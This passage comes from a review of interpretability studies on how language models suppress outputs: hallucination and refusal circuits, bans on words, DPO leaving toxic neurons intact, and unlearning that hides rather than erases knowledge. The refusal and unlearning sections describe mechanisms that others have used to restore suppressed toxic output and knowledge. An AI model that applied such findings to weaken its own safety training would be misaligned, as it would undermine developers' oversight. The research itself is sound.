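| Jordan, "known answer" forced down | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Weakly active |
| Jordan, "unfamiliar name" forced up | 4 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Off |

In the last row, the "known answer" features are still active, and their inhibition outweighs the extra input. In the row above it, the default refusal returns without input from an unfamiliar name, which might be why the model hedged rather than apologising outright. But nobody has measured these inputs in a way that would confirm this, and the circuit may be incomplete.

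A more serious problem is that the interventions had interesting effects only when the researchers pushed the features well beyond their activity on the original prompts. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also usually inhibited a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, which goes further than switching it off.

At those strengths, the "known answer" features turn off the apology. The experiments don't show how much these features contribute at their normal levels.

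### When a familiar name releases the block by mistake

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model apologised and said it couldn't confidently name one.

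On the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan case were active. Activating them made the model invent an answer, and stronger activation increased the effect. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, though less so than for Jordan. Inhibiting these features substantially made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually refused.

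The simplest explanation is that Karpathy's name alone activated the features that inhibit the default refusal. Haiku had learned enough about him to recognise the name, but apparently not enough to name one of his papers. With the refusal suppressed, the model still had to produce a title, and a famous paper from the right field is a plausible guess.

Haiku uses familiarity with a person as a proxy for knowledge of a particular fact about that person. The two often go together, so the mistake is most likely when the person is well known but the question is obscure. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small fail in a similar way when both names in a sentence are repeated.

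This is one hallucination on one prompt, and the researchers don't estimate how many others have the same cause. They also leave open whether the circuit reflects knowledge of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the names in the question.

### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. The Batkin and Jordan graphs are therefore good evidence that such a circuit exists in Haiku, but not that it is responsible every time the model declines to answer.

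Because the graphs show only active features by default, they can also miss features that a suppressor has silenced. On the Jordan prompt, an ordinary graph traced back from "Basketball" would show what promoted the word but not the silent "can't answer" features that would have prevented it. Suppressors that lower a word's score are easier to see because they are active themselves. The researchers often saw late features of this kind become active just before a word such as "Austin", much like the suppression neurons in GPT-2.

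To find the inactive features, the researchers compared prompts that differed in whether the model recognised the name. If a feature was active on one prompt in a pair, they included it as a candidate when analysing the other, even if it was inactive there. They could then trace what was inhibiting the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt. This method works only if a researcher already suspects which feature is being inhibited and can write a prompt that activates it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a less directed search, in which researchers would ablate active features one at a time and look for inactive features that switch on.

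Looking at the connection strengths directly, without any prompt, doesn't solve the problem, because many of these connections are meaningless interference. An obvious filter, keeping only pairs of features that are often active together, would discard the strongest inhibitory connections, because two features are rarely active together if one reliably silences the other.

The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they also can't show a feature stopping a head from reading a name. Kamath and colleagues later developed a method for this, but the published account of the "can't answer" circuit doesn't use it.

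Some of the evidence from interventions is also weaker than it looks. The researchers set up these experiments in a way that guarantees features before a chosen layer respond exactly as the graph predicts, so they regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually change several features together, try different layers and report the one with the largest effect, which is a coarse test of such a detailed graph. When they made the same change in the stand-in and the real model, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

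### Known and unknown names in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have studied the same question in open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find related features in the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rebuilds a model's activity at one layer from a small number of features.

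The researchers asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did, and reversed the subtraction to find features for known names. The best features worked for all four types of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film "12 Angry Men" from the invented "20 Angry Men".

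The researchers tested these features in Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature's direction to the residual stream made the chat model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse to say where the basketball player LeBron James was born. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in that direction, refusals became much rarer. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

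Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, though it did make the model invent a birth date for a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The results for Gemma therefore give more support to the part of the Haiku circuit in which unfamiliarity promotes refusal than to the part in which familiarity suppresses it.

These features also affect attention, which the Haiku graphs couldn't show. In Gemma, certain late attention heads fetch facts from the position of a name, and they attend to it more when the name is known. Adding the "unknown" feature at the name lowered this attention even for known names, while adding the "known" feature raised it. An unfamiliar name may therefore both promote a refusal and make it harder for the model to retrieve an answer.

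Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the base model. The features still affected refusals in the chat model, so chat training probably linked refusal to a distinction the model could already make.

### The same features at natural strength

Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma very strongly, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same two features matter at the levels they reach in ordinary use.

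Steering with the "unknown" feature reproduced the original effect in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 400 questions about unknown names, it raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. The next test changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Setting it to the value the original steering produces raised the share by 12 points.

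Che and Li also copied feature values between matched questions about known and unknown names. If copying the "unknown" value into a question about a known name makes the model decline more often, the share of the normal difference that the copied value reproduces is

(rate after copying − normal rate for known names) / (normal rate for unknown names − normal rate for known names)

A share of 1 would mean that the value alone reproduces the behaviour. Copying in the other direction shows how much of the difference disappears without the usual value. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on whole directions in the residual stream, which they found by subtracting the average activity for known names from the average for unknown names.

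| What they copied | Share reproduced | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, "known" feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, whole direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole direction | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The normal difference in Gemma was 27.7 percentage points, so a share of 0.12 is only about 3 points. None of the four results for single features was clearly different from zero. The method can detect larger effects, since both shares were about 0.95 when the researchers used it on grammatical features that help a small model choose between "is" and "are".

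The whole directions did better. In Llama, copying the value for unknown names was nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour, but removing it had little effect. The researchers suggest that later components may compensate for the removal, as they do in GPT-2 small when name movers are missing. In Gemma, removal had a larger effect than copying.

Another experiment used two names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation, "BFP4F". Using the common name made Gemma's answers 11.2 points more accurate and increased the activation of the "known" feature. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name into the prompt with the rare one recovered almost all of the gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none. The residual stream at the name therefore contains the information that helps the model answer, but this feature carries hardly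 any of it.

These results make the high intervention strengths used in Haiku a more serious concern. A feature can track whether a name is familiar and change the model's behaviour when researchers push it hard, yet contribute little in an ordinary run. The results don't refute the Haiku circuit, because Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of features in a different model. Nobody has published the same test for Haiku's "known answer" features.

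### Recognising a fake without declining to answer

Familiarity doesn't reliably control refusals, because a model that can tell real names from invented ones may still answer questions about the invented ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about places such as Norlandia, which doesn't exist. From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier using the model's activity separated real from invented names perfectly, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones.

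One feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change the number of refusals. Ferrando and colleagues had steered with a different feature, in layer 15 of the same 26-layer model. Layer 22 may be too late to affect the decision, or its feature may distinguish invented names from real ones without helping to cause a refusal.

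Galeone and colleagues compared a direction that detects invented names with one that produces refusals. Their cosine similarity was only 0.12, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It was nearly the same before and after chat training. Adding a different detection direction, which they built from the average activity for invented and real names, made the model refuse less often.

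The low similarity between the detection and refusal directions doesn't by itself prove that detection and refusal are disconnected, because many different directions can detect the same thing. The researchers also found that the angle doesn't predict how easily a behaviour can be steered. Their better evidence for a disconnect is that the detectors worked but the interventions mostly failed. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction partly connected the two. For plausible-sounding invented facts, such as a "Treaty of Valmora", this raised refusals from 13% to 60%, while the model wrongly refused 1.8% of real questions.

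The same gap shows up in what models write. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on programming requests that involve impossible tasks or nonexistent software components. Of the responses that invented something, 66% were confident fabrications. Based on the pattern across models, the paper argues that models first learn to notice a suspect request, at which point they hedge but still comply, and only later learn to refuse. The study looked only at responses, so it can't show which internal connection is missing.

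### Models that answer by default

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe nearly the reverse of the Haiku circuit. They studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families, on questions that nobody could answer from the information available. Some asked about things with no definite answer, and others relied on a passage with the necessary facts missing. For each question, the researchers compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance:

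margin = best answering logit − best abstaining logit

A positive margin favors answering. Just before the first word of the response, the margin was zero or higher for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions.

In all ten models, a small set of attention heads and MLPs accounted for much of the preference between answering and abstaining. Components that promote answering tended to come earlier than those that promote abstaining. Even when a model correctly declined, support for answering built up over the first 80% of its layers before the late components reversed it. These late components were often too weak to do so. Amplifying them up to threefold reduced wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%.

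These models seem to answer by default and abstain through a late correction, whereas Haiku apologises by default and answers only when that default is suppressed. The contrast might come from the questions as well as from differences between the models. An unanswerable question can be entirely about familiar things, and in a circuit like Haiku's, familiar names would suppress the default refusal. A late correction could then be all that stops the model from answering.

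The measurements could also give different results for the same circuit. Nguyen and colleagues calculate layer-by-layer totals by adding up what each component contributes directly to the output. A feature that suppresses a refusal feature in an early layer contributes nothing directly to either score, so its effect would appear only as weaker support for abstaining in later layers. The study would need to trace connections between components to rule out such a feature.

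Training a small classifier on the components' contributions worked better than amplifying the components. The classifier was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own margins and reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models' components therefore contain more information about whether a question is answerable than the models use when they respond.

### Another default that other features release

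*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the closest parallel to the Haiku circuit. Researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. "Gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "No" by default. Earlier "evidence carrier" features respond to the added vector and inhibit the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these inhibit the same set of gates.

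This circuit is absent from the base model, which answered yes in 42.3% of the trials without an injection, about as often as in those with one. To see when the default appears, the researchers tested saved copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of its training. The model began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one after training on pairs of better and worse responses, but not after training on example responses alone.

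*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later found a small circuit of attention heads for the same task, including a head-level version of the gate, in three model families. This makes it less likely that the default and its release are specific to one model or one way of extracting features.

Like the gates, the direction associated with refusing harmful requests helped keep Gemma 3 from reporting injections. When the researchers removed this direction, the model detected 63.8% of weaker injections, up from 10.8%. It also began to report injections in 7.3% of the trials that had none.

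## Suppression produced by instructions and by fine-tuning

Users often ask a model to withhold something, such as any mention of a particular topic. Developers can make such a change permanent by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a narrower set of examples. Either way, the unwanted output usually becomes rarer, but that alone doesn't show whether the model has stopped computing it or has only stopped writing it.

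### Told not to mention a white bear

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that people who try not to think of a white bear can find the thought harder to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 136 prompts about 17 concepts, including weapons, self-harm and politics, and gave the model five versions of each prompt.

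| Condition | Added to "Describe an arctic environment." |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Banned | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirectly banned | A ban on alluding to a large white mammal from the Arctic |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers." |

To measure how much of the concept remained inside the model, they trained linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activity h at one layer and returns a score between 0 and 1:

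score = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w and the number b come from training on sentences that evoke the concept and similar sentences that don't. The researchers subtracted the score in the absent condition from the score after a ban, and the result depended on which tokens they included.

| Tokens included | Largest difference | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.278 | 3 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.632 | 1 |
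| Tokens linked to the concept | 0.810 | 4 |

The concept was therefore easier to detect after a ban than when nobody had mentioned it. But the ban contains the words "white bear", and the two larger figures include the model's activity on those words. Detecting the concept there in the first few layers mostly shows that the model has processed its instructions. The last token is a fairer test, and there the difference peaked in layers 1 to 4 and then shrank, whereas the score stayed high through the later layers when the prompt had asked for a white bear.

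The indirect ban avoids the exact words but still describes the animal, so it only partly solves this problem. Using indirect bans, Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order in Llama, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: the score was highest when the prompt requested the concept, lower when the prompt banned it, and lowest when the prompt didn't mention it. They did not consistently find a full white bear effect, in which the ban would produce the highest score.

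On average, the model attended slightly less to the concept's tokens after a ban than after a request to include the concept. A few heads attended to them more after a ban. Head 4 in layer 14, for example, gave them 0.068 more of its attention. Such a head might help the model avoid the word, but the researchers didn't test this by removing it.

Llama used the forbidden words in 10.0% of its outputs in the absent condition and in none after a ban. The ban may have been less effective than this suggests, because the researchers excluded outputs that broke the ban from their suppression analyses and may have done so here too. Outputs after a ban were also slightly closer in meaning to the concept than those in the absent condition, by 0.012 on a similarity score. For example, when the prompt banned self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The ban itself could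 explain this similarity, since it mentions a subject that the original prompt may never have raised.

### Told not to think about a word

Anthropic's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published in October 2025, avoid part of the problem with the probes by measuring the concept while the model is writing about something else. The experimenters gave a Claude model a sentence to write out and told it either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. On each token of the sentence, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and a vector for that word.

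All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. The instruction mattered more than the negative word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the sentences "There is such thing as aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums" produced either no difference or a much smaller one than the two commands did.

In Opus 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the next word. It was still above the baseline at that layer in the older Claude 3 models.

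*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, a forum post, reports the same test on 14 open models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. It used a stricter baseline, the range of similarities to completely unrelated words. With "don't think", the representation was near this baseline and often slightly above it. The gap between the two commands showed no clear trend with model size.

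The post favours a simple explanation proposed in the Anthropic paper. The instruction may mark the sentence's tokens as more or less worth attending to, which would draw attention heads towards the concept or turn them away. If so, "don't think about aquariums" would work by upstream inhibition, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do. Neither study traced the heads involved.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) reports similar results, using the Jacobian lens to read words from the model's intermediate layers. A concept appeared less often when the prompt told the model not to think about it than when the prompt asked it to, but much more often than when the prompt didn't mention the concept. The words "damn" and "failure" also appeared frequently. Anthropic suggests that the model was recognising its own lapse, but it could also associate these words with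 text about someone failing to avoid a thought.

### Out of the text but still inside

A model told not to mention white bears may comply because it has no active representation of them, or because it represents them but gives the word a low score. There is strong evidence that the model represents white bears while it processes the instruction, and weaker evidence that it still does once it starts to write. Some trace of them is unavoidable, because the model can't follow the instruction without processing what it forbids.

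Detecting a concept in a model doesn't show that the model uses it, as the feature for familiar names in Gemma illustrated. Ramnauth and Scassellati also call their evidence correlational.

The lingering representation might be part of what triggers the suppression, since something in the model has to specify which word to avoid, or it might be what is left of the suppressed target. Removing it while the model follows a ban would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model then used the forbidden word more often, the representation was helping to enforce the ban, and if it used the word less often, the representation was making the word more likely.

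### Why a ban can fail

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied bans on single words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model had to answer in exactly one word, with or without an instruction not to use the obvious one. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place.

The best predictor of failure was P₀, the probability of the word without the ban. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. A fitted curve describes the trend:

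probability of breaking the ban = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

This gives about 5% when P₀ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. The results for individual prompts are less smooth than this curve, which makes the ban look like a partial correction that a strong prediction can overcome. The next table sorts the prompts by whether the model's most likely answer obeyed the ban.

| P₀ | Outcome | Prompts | Average change in the word's probability |
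|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Obeyed | 942 | −0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Broken | 62 | +0.41 |
| 0.8 or higher | Obeyed | 465 | −0.90 |
| 0.8 or higher | Broken | 438 | −0.19 |

When the model strongly expected a word, banning it either removed nearly all of the word's probability or left most of it in place. The ban acted more like a switch that sometimes fails than a correction that always subtracts the same amount. But sorting prompts by outcome exaggerates the contrast, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word is still probable.

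Using the logit lens, Rana found that the forbidden word had almost no probability until layer 22 of 28, counting from zero. When the model obeyed the ban, the probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell, but when it failed, the probability kept rising. So even a successful ban seems to act partly as output suppression, lowering the probability of a word that the late layers have already begun to promote.

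Rana also measured direct contributions to the forbidden word's logit for the prompts with high P₀. In the last layer, the MLP added 12.4 and attention subtracted 0.8 when the model failed, compared with 9.7 and 1.2 when it succeeded. Contributions to competing words matter too, so patching gives better evidence. When Rana replaced activity in layers 20 to 27 with activity from a run without the ban, the forbidden word's probability rose by up to 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed. Replacing activity in early layers had no effect.

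In most such failures, the ban suppressed the word, but too weakly. A popular explanation is that naming a word primes the model to say it, but the ban raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures, and it also did so in 13% of successes. Attention doesn't explain the failures either, because the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

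Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a stronger rebound. They told nine models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. The probability was higher soon after the ban than after a long stretch of text, especially if that text was about a related subject. An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters showed little or no rebound. Of more than 1,000 attention heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The heads that suppressed the word most were in layers 8 to 13, and those that amplified it most were in layers 12 to 17.

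The study's main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability much later. A word that has just appeared may be more likely to recur whether or not the prompt bans it, so this measure can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word. The study also describes head 10.7 in GPT-2 small as lowering the probability of words that an instruction forbids, but McDougall and colleagues found that the head responds to what the model is about to repeat.

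Bans work better when the model has other ways to express an idea. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 Italian cards from the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any word on a forbidden list. Adding the ban to the prompt raised the share of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions that followed the rules from 34.0% to 91.2%. An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters followed the rules 97.4% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 72.2% of the time when it didn't.

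They also tried to suppress the forbidden words inside Gemma without mentioning them in the prompt. For each word, they picked the feature that responded most strongly to it and pushed the residual stream away from that feature's direction. Only 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules. The method used one feature per word at one late layer, so it may have missed much of what promotes the word.

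When Gemma then tried to guess the words, its top ten guesses included the right answer for 21.1% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% after an ordinary ban. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the model lost access to the forbidden words but kept the associated ideas. However, these descriptions also contained more forbidden words, which make good clues.

### Preference training leaves toxic neurons in place

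Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could in principle remove the source of an unwanted output. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Training can lower the loss by making the preferred response more likely, the rejected one less likely, or both, and the formula doesn't specify which internal parts should change.

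Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They built 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia text, but stopped training after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Before the training, they trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked out the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe's. Many of these neurons promote swear words or insults. Subtracting the output vector of one of them from the last layer lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

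DPO barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons were less active, because DPO had shifted the residual stream away from their input vectors.

The shift came from small changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons are inactive on a given prompt, which in GPT-2 means their activity is slightly below zero. If an inactive neuron has an activity of −0.1 and training moves its output vector by −1 along some direction, the neuron now adds 0.1 more along that direction. Lee and colleagues found that many output vectors had moved in the opposite direction from the residual stream, as this explanation requires.

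This is upstream inhibition, because the toxic neurons can still promote toxic words but less often receive the input that activates them. Thousands of neurons each contribute a little to the shift, so there is no single suppressor, like those in earlier sections, to find and strengthen.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether lower activity in toxic neurons explains the improvement. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same kind of training pairs. In each original model, they then set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. If these neurons were responsible for the change, the original model should have become about as harmless as the trained one.

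| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, four groups changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons explained 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. Under a stricter definition that counted only neurons that clearly promote toxic words, the range was 0.4% to 20%.

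The rest of the reduction came from small changes in activity across all the MLPs. Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron wrote along the toxic direction before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less along it afterwards and the others wrote more, so the overall reduction was the net effect of opposing changes.

The researchers divided the neurons that improved into four groups, by whether their output vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was originally positive or negative. Activity fell in neurons that point towards toxicity and rose in those that point away from it. DPO therefore increased the suppression of toxic words as well as reducing their promotion.

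Changing all four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. This is weaker evidence for a specific mechanism than it may seem, since the four groups together contain more than half of all MLP neurons and the researchers selected them because DPO had moved them in the helpful direction. They think that changing only these groups can beat DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO moved the wrong way.

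Both studies found that DPO changes the weights very little, spreads its effect widely and leaves the toxic neurons intact, but they differ on how much the drop in those neurons' activity matters. Lee and colleagues treat it as the main way the model avoids toxic text, while Yang and colleagues find that it explains less than half of the effect even in GPT-2 medium, which both studies used.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with a single toxic vector doesn't settle this, because subtracting the vector at the last layer makes toxic words less likely regardless of which parts of the model promoted them. It therefore doesn't measure how much the vector's neuron had contributed. Yang and colleagues' test is more direct, although self-repair could make the toxic neurons look less important than they are in a normal run. Self-repair would have to be very strong to explain the results in Llama and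 Gemma.

### Erased or only unexpressed

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or information about weapons. A model that stops answering questions on a subject may have lost the information, or may still contain it but no longer express it. Tests that only count correct answers can't distinguish these two cases, just as a low toxicity score couldn't show that GPT-2 medium still had its toxic neurons.

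Researchers have restored toxic output after DPO and knowledge after unlearning, so neither kind of training reliably erases what it suppresses.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the pressure to stay close to the original model is partly responsible. Changing every weight slightly reduces general performance only a little, while deleting a component could damage other abilities that rely on it. They contrast their result with an earlier study of fine-tuning on artificial tasks, where the model learned local "wrappers" in its late layers. The model's original abilities also remained largely intact in that study.

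They ask whether training could remove the parts that produce the unwanted output, for example by updating only those weights, but they didn't try this. Results from larger models suggest it would be difficult. If toxic neurons account for only 3% of DPO's effect in Llama, changing them alone may achieve little.

If a probe of the model's internals still finds the knowledge and the model can still use it, training hasn't erased it. Finding nothing doesn't confirm erasure, because the model may store the knowledge in a form the probe can't detect.

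### Refusal as a rival response

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either product alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first word, "I", because Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize". They also made attribution graphs for 200 other harmful requests and examined the connections between features across prompts.

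Some of the features involved respond to a particular danger, such as backdoors in software, and are active mostly in ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining. They activate more general features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a conversation with an assistant. The general features then activate refusal features. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Their output vectors formed several loose groups, so refusal seems to involve more than one yes-or-no test.

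The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general response. They support this with the finding that very few refusal features appeared when they extracted features using only pretraining text. This remains a hypothesis, and comparing the connections between the same features before and after fine-tuning would test it more directly.

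In this account, every link from recognizing harm to refusing is positive. The circuit raises the refusal's logit, which makes a helpful answer less probable even if nothing lowers that answer's own logit, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Once the response begins with "I apologize", the rest of a refusal is likely to follow.

Haiku's default "can't answer" features also hold back answers by promoting an apology. Its refusal features therefore act as an off-switch in the sense that they lower the probability of the helpful response, but they don't necessarily lower its logit or stop the computation behind it.

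Refusal training may also inhibit that computation, but a graph traced back from "I" could easily leave this out because it shows only active features by default.

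## Experiments that use suppression to control behaviour

Researchers have also changed suppression directly, some by strengthening or weakening existing attention heads and others by adding a vector to the residual stream. A useful test is a prompt that contradicts a fact the model learned in training, because the remembered answer and the one in the prompt are easy to tell apart.

### Choosing between memory and the prompt

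In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia-1.4B statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across nearly 63,000 such prompts, the model gave the capital in the prompt 26% of the time and the one it had memorized 43% of the time.

The researchers used direct logit attribution to find a head in layer 15 that favoured the remembered capital. They multiplied the head's value vectors, and so everything it writes, by −0.7. The model then gave the capital in the prompt 86.2% of the time and the remembered one 4% of the time. The negative multiplier made the head write against the remembered capital, turning it from a promoter into an output suppressor, whereas a multiplier of zero would have switched it off.

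Moving the model the other way was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered capitals only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that much of the remembered information comes from MLPs, in which case changing attention alone may not be enough.

The intervention also failed on other subjects. The head writes mostly in directions that correspond to geographical words. With the same setting on CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of fact, the model gave both the remembered answer and the one in the prompt less often, and gave other answers more often.

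In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) strengthened heads that already act as suppressors. Their "Redefine" prompts state a falsehood, then give GPT-2 small the same sentence to complete. When they multiplied by five the attention from the last word to the false word in heads 10.7 and 11.10, true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised true answers from 30% to 50%.

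The intervention changed only two of 33,264 attention values in GPT-2. At normal strength, each of the two heads lowers the false word's logit by about 1.1, and neither does much to promote the true word.

The researchers multiplied the attention weights after the softmax, so they no longer had to sum to one. A weight of 0.4 would become 2, above the softmax maximum of 1. This lets a copy-suppressing head subtract more than it normally could. The experiment shows that the head writes in a useful direction, but not that the model could suppress the false answer this strongly in a normal run.

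### The right strength depends on the wording

Campregher and colleagues, who showed that these heads suppress copying in general, also tested how much the result depends on the prompt's wording. Replacing "Redefine" with phrases such as "This is true" didn't change which answer the important GPT-2 heads favoured. Changing the sentence structure had a larger effect. This table shows how many true answers GPT-2 gave in 10,000 prompts.

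| First sentence | Second sentence | Normal attention | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| "Consider X. It ..." | "Consider X. It ..." | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |
| Plain | "Consider X. It ..." | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 |
| "Consider X. It ..." | Plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |

Multiplying the normal attention by ten worked best when the two sentences had the same structure. When the structures differed, multiplying by five worked better, and doubling that reduced the number of true answers by more than 2,000 in both cases shown. The researchers suggest that matching sentences make the model copy more strongly, so the suppression has to be stronger too. A single multiplier for all prompts would therefore suppress too little on some and too much on others.

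Which heads mattered also depended more on the kind of answer than on the kind of subject. In Pythia-6.9B, head 21.7 favoured the true answer mainly when that answer was an organisation, and head 20.18 did so mainly when it was something else, such as a place or a language. This fits the geographical head's failure on CounterFact.

### Heads that change sides

Heads like these, which researchers often call "memory heads" and "context heads", can change roles depending on the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this in the 2-billion-parameter model of Google's first Gemma family. In one set of prompts, a single sentence gave a false capital. In another, a paragraph supported the false answer with made-up evidence. Two of the four heads with the most influence in the single-sentence prompts had the opposite effect in the paragraph prompts.

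The researchers ranked heads by how much removing each one alone helped the model give the remembered answer. Removing several together on the paragraph prompts caused a further problem.

| Heads removed | Probability of the remembered answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best one | 0.12 |
| Best three | 0.24 |
| Best ten | 0.14 |

Removing each head on its own helped, but removing ten together helped less than removing three. Li and colleagues think this happens because changing an early head also changes what later heads receive, so a later head may no longer behave as it did when the researchers tested it.

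The solution is to choose a few heads whose effect has the same sign in every type of prompt, then run the model twice. The first run records what these heads write. The second adds scaled copies of the recordings, some positive and some negative, to the heads' outputs. Because the first run is unmodified, the other interventions can't distort the recordings. This method beat earlier ones in most tests on six models, but it requires an extra run for each prompt.

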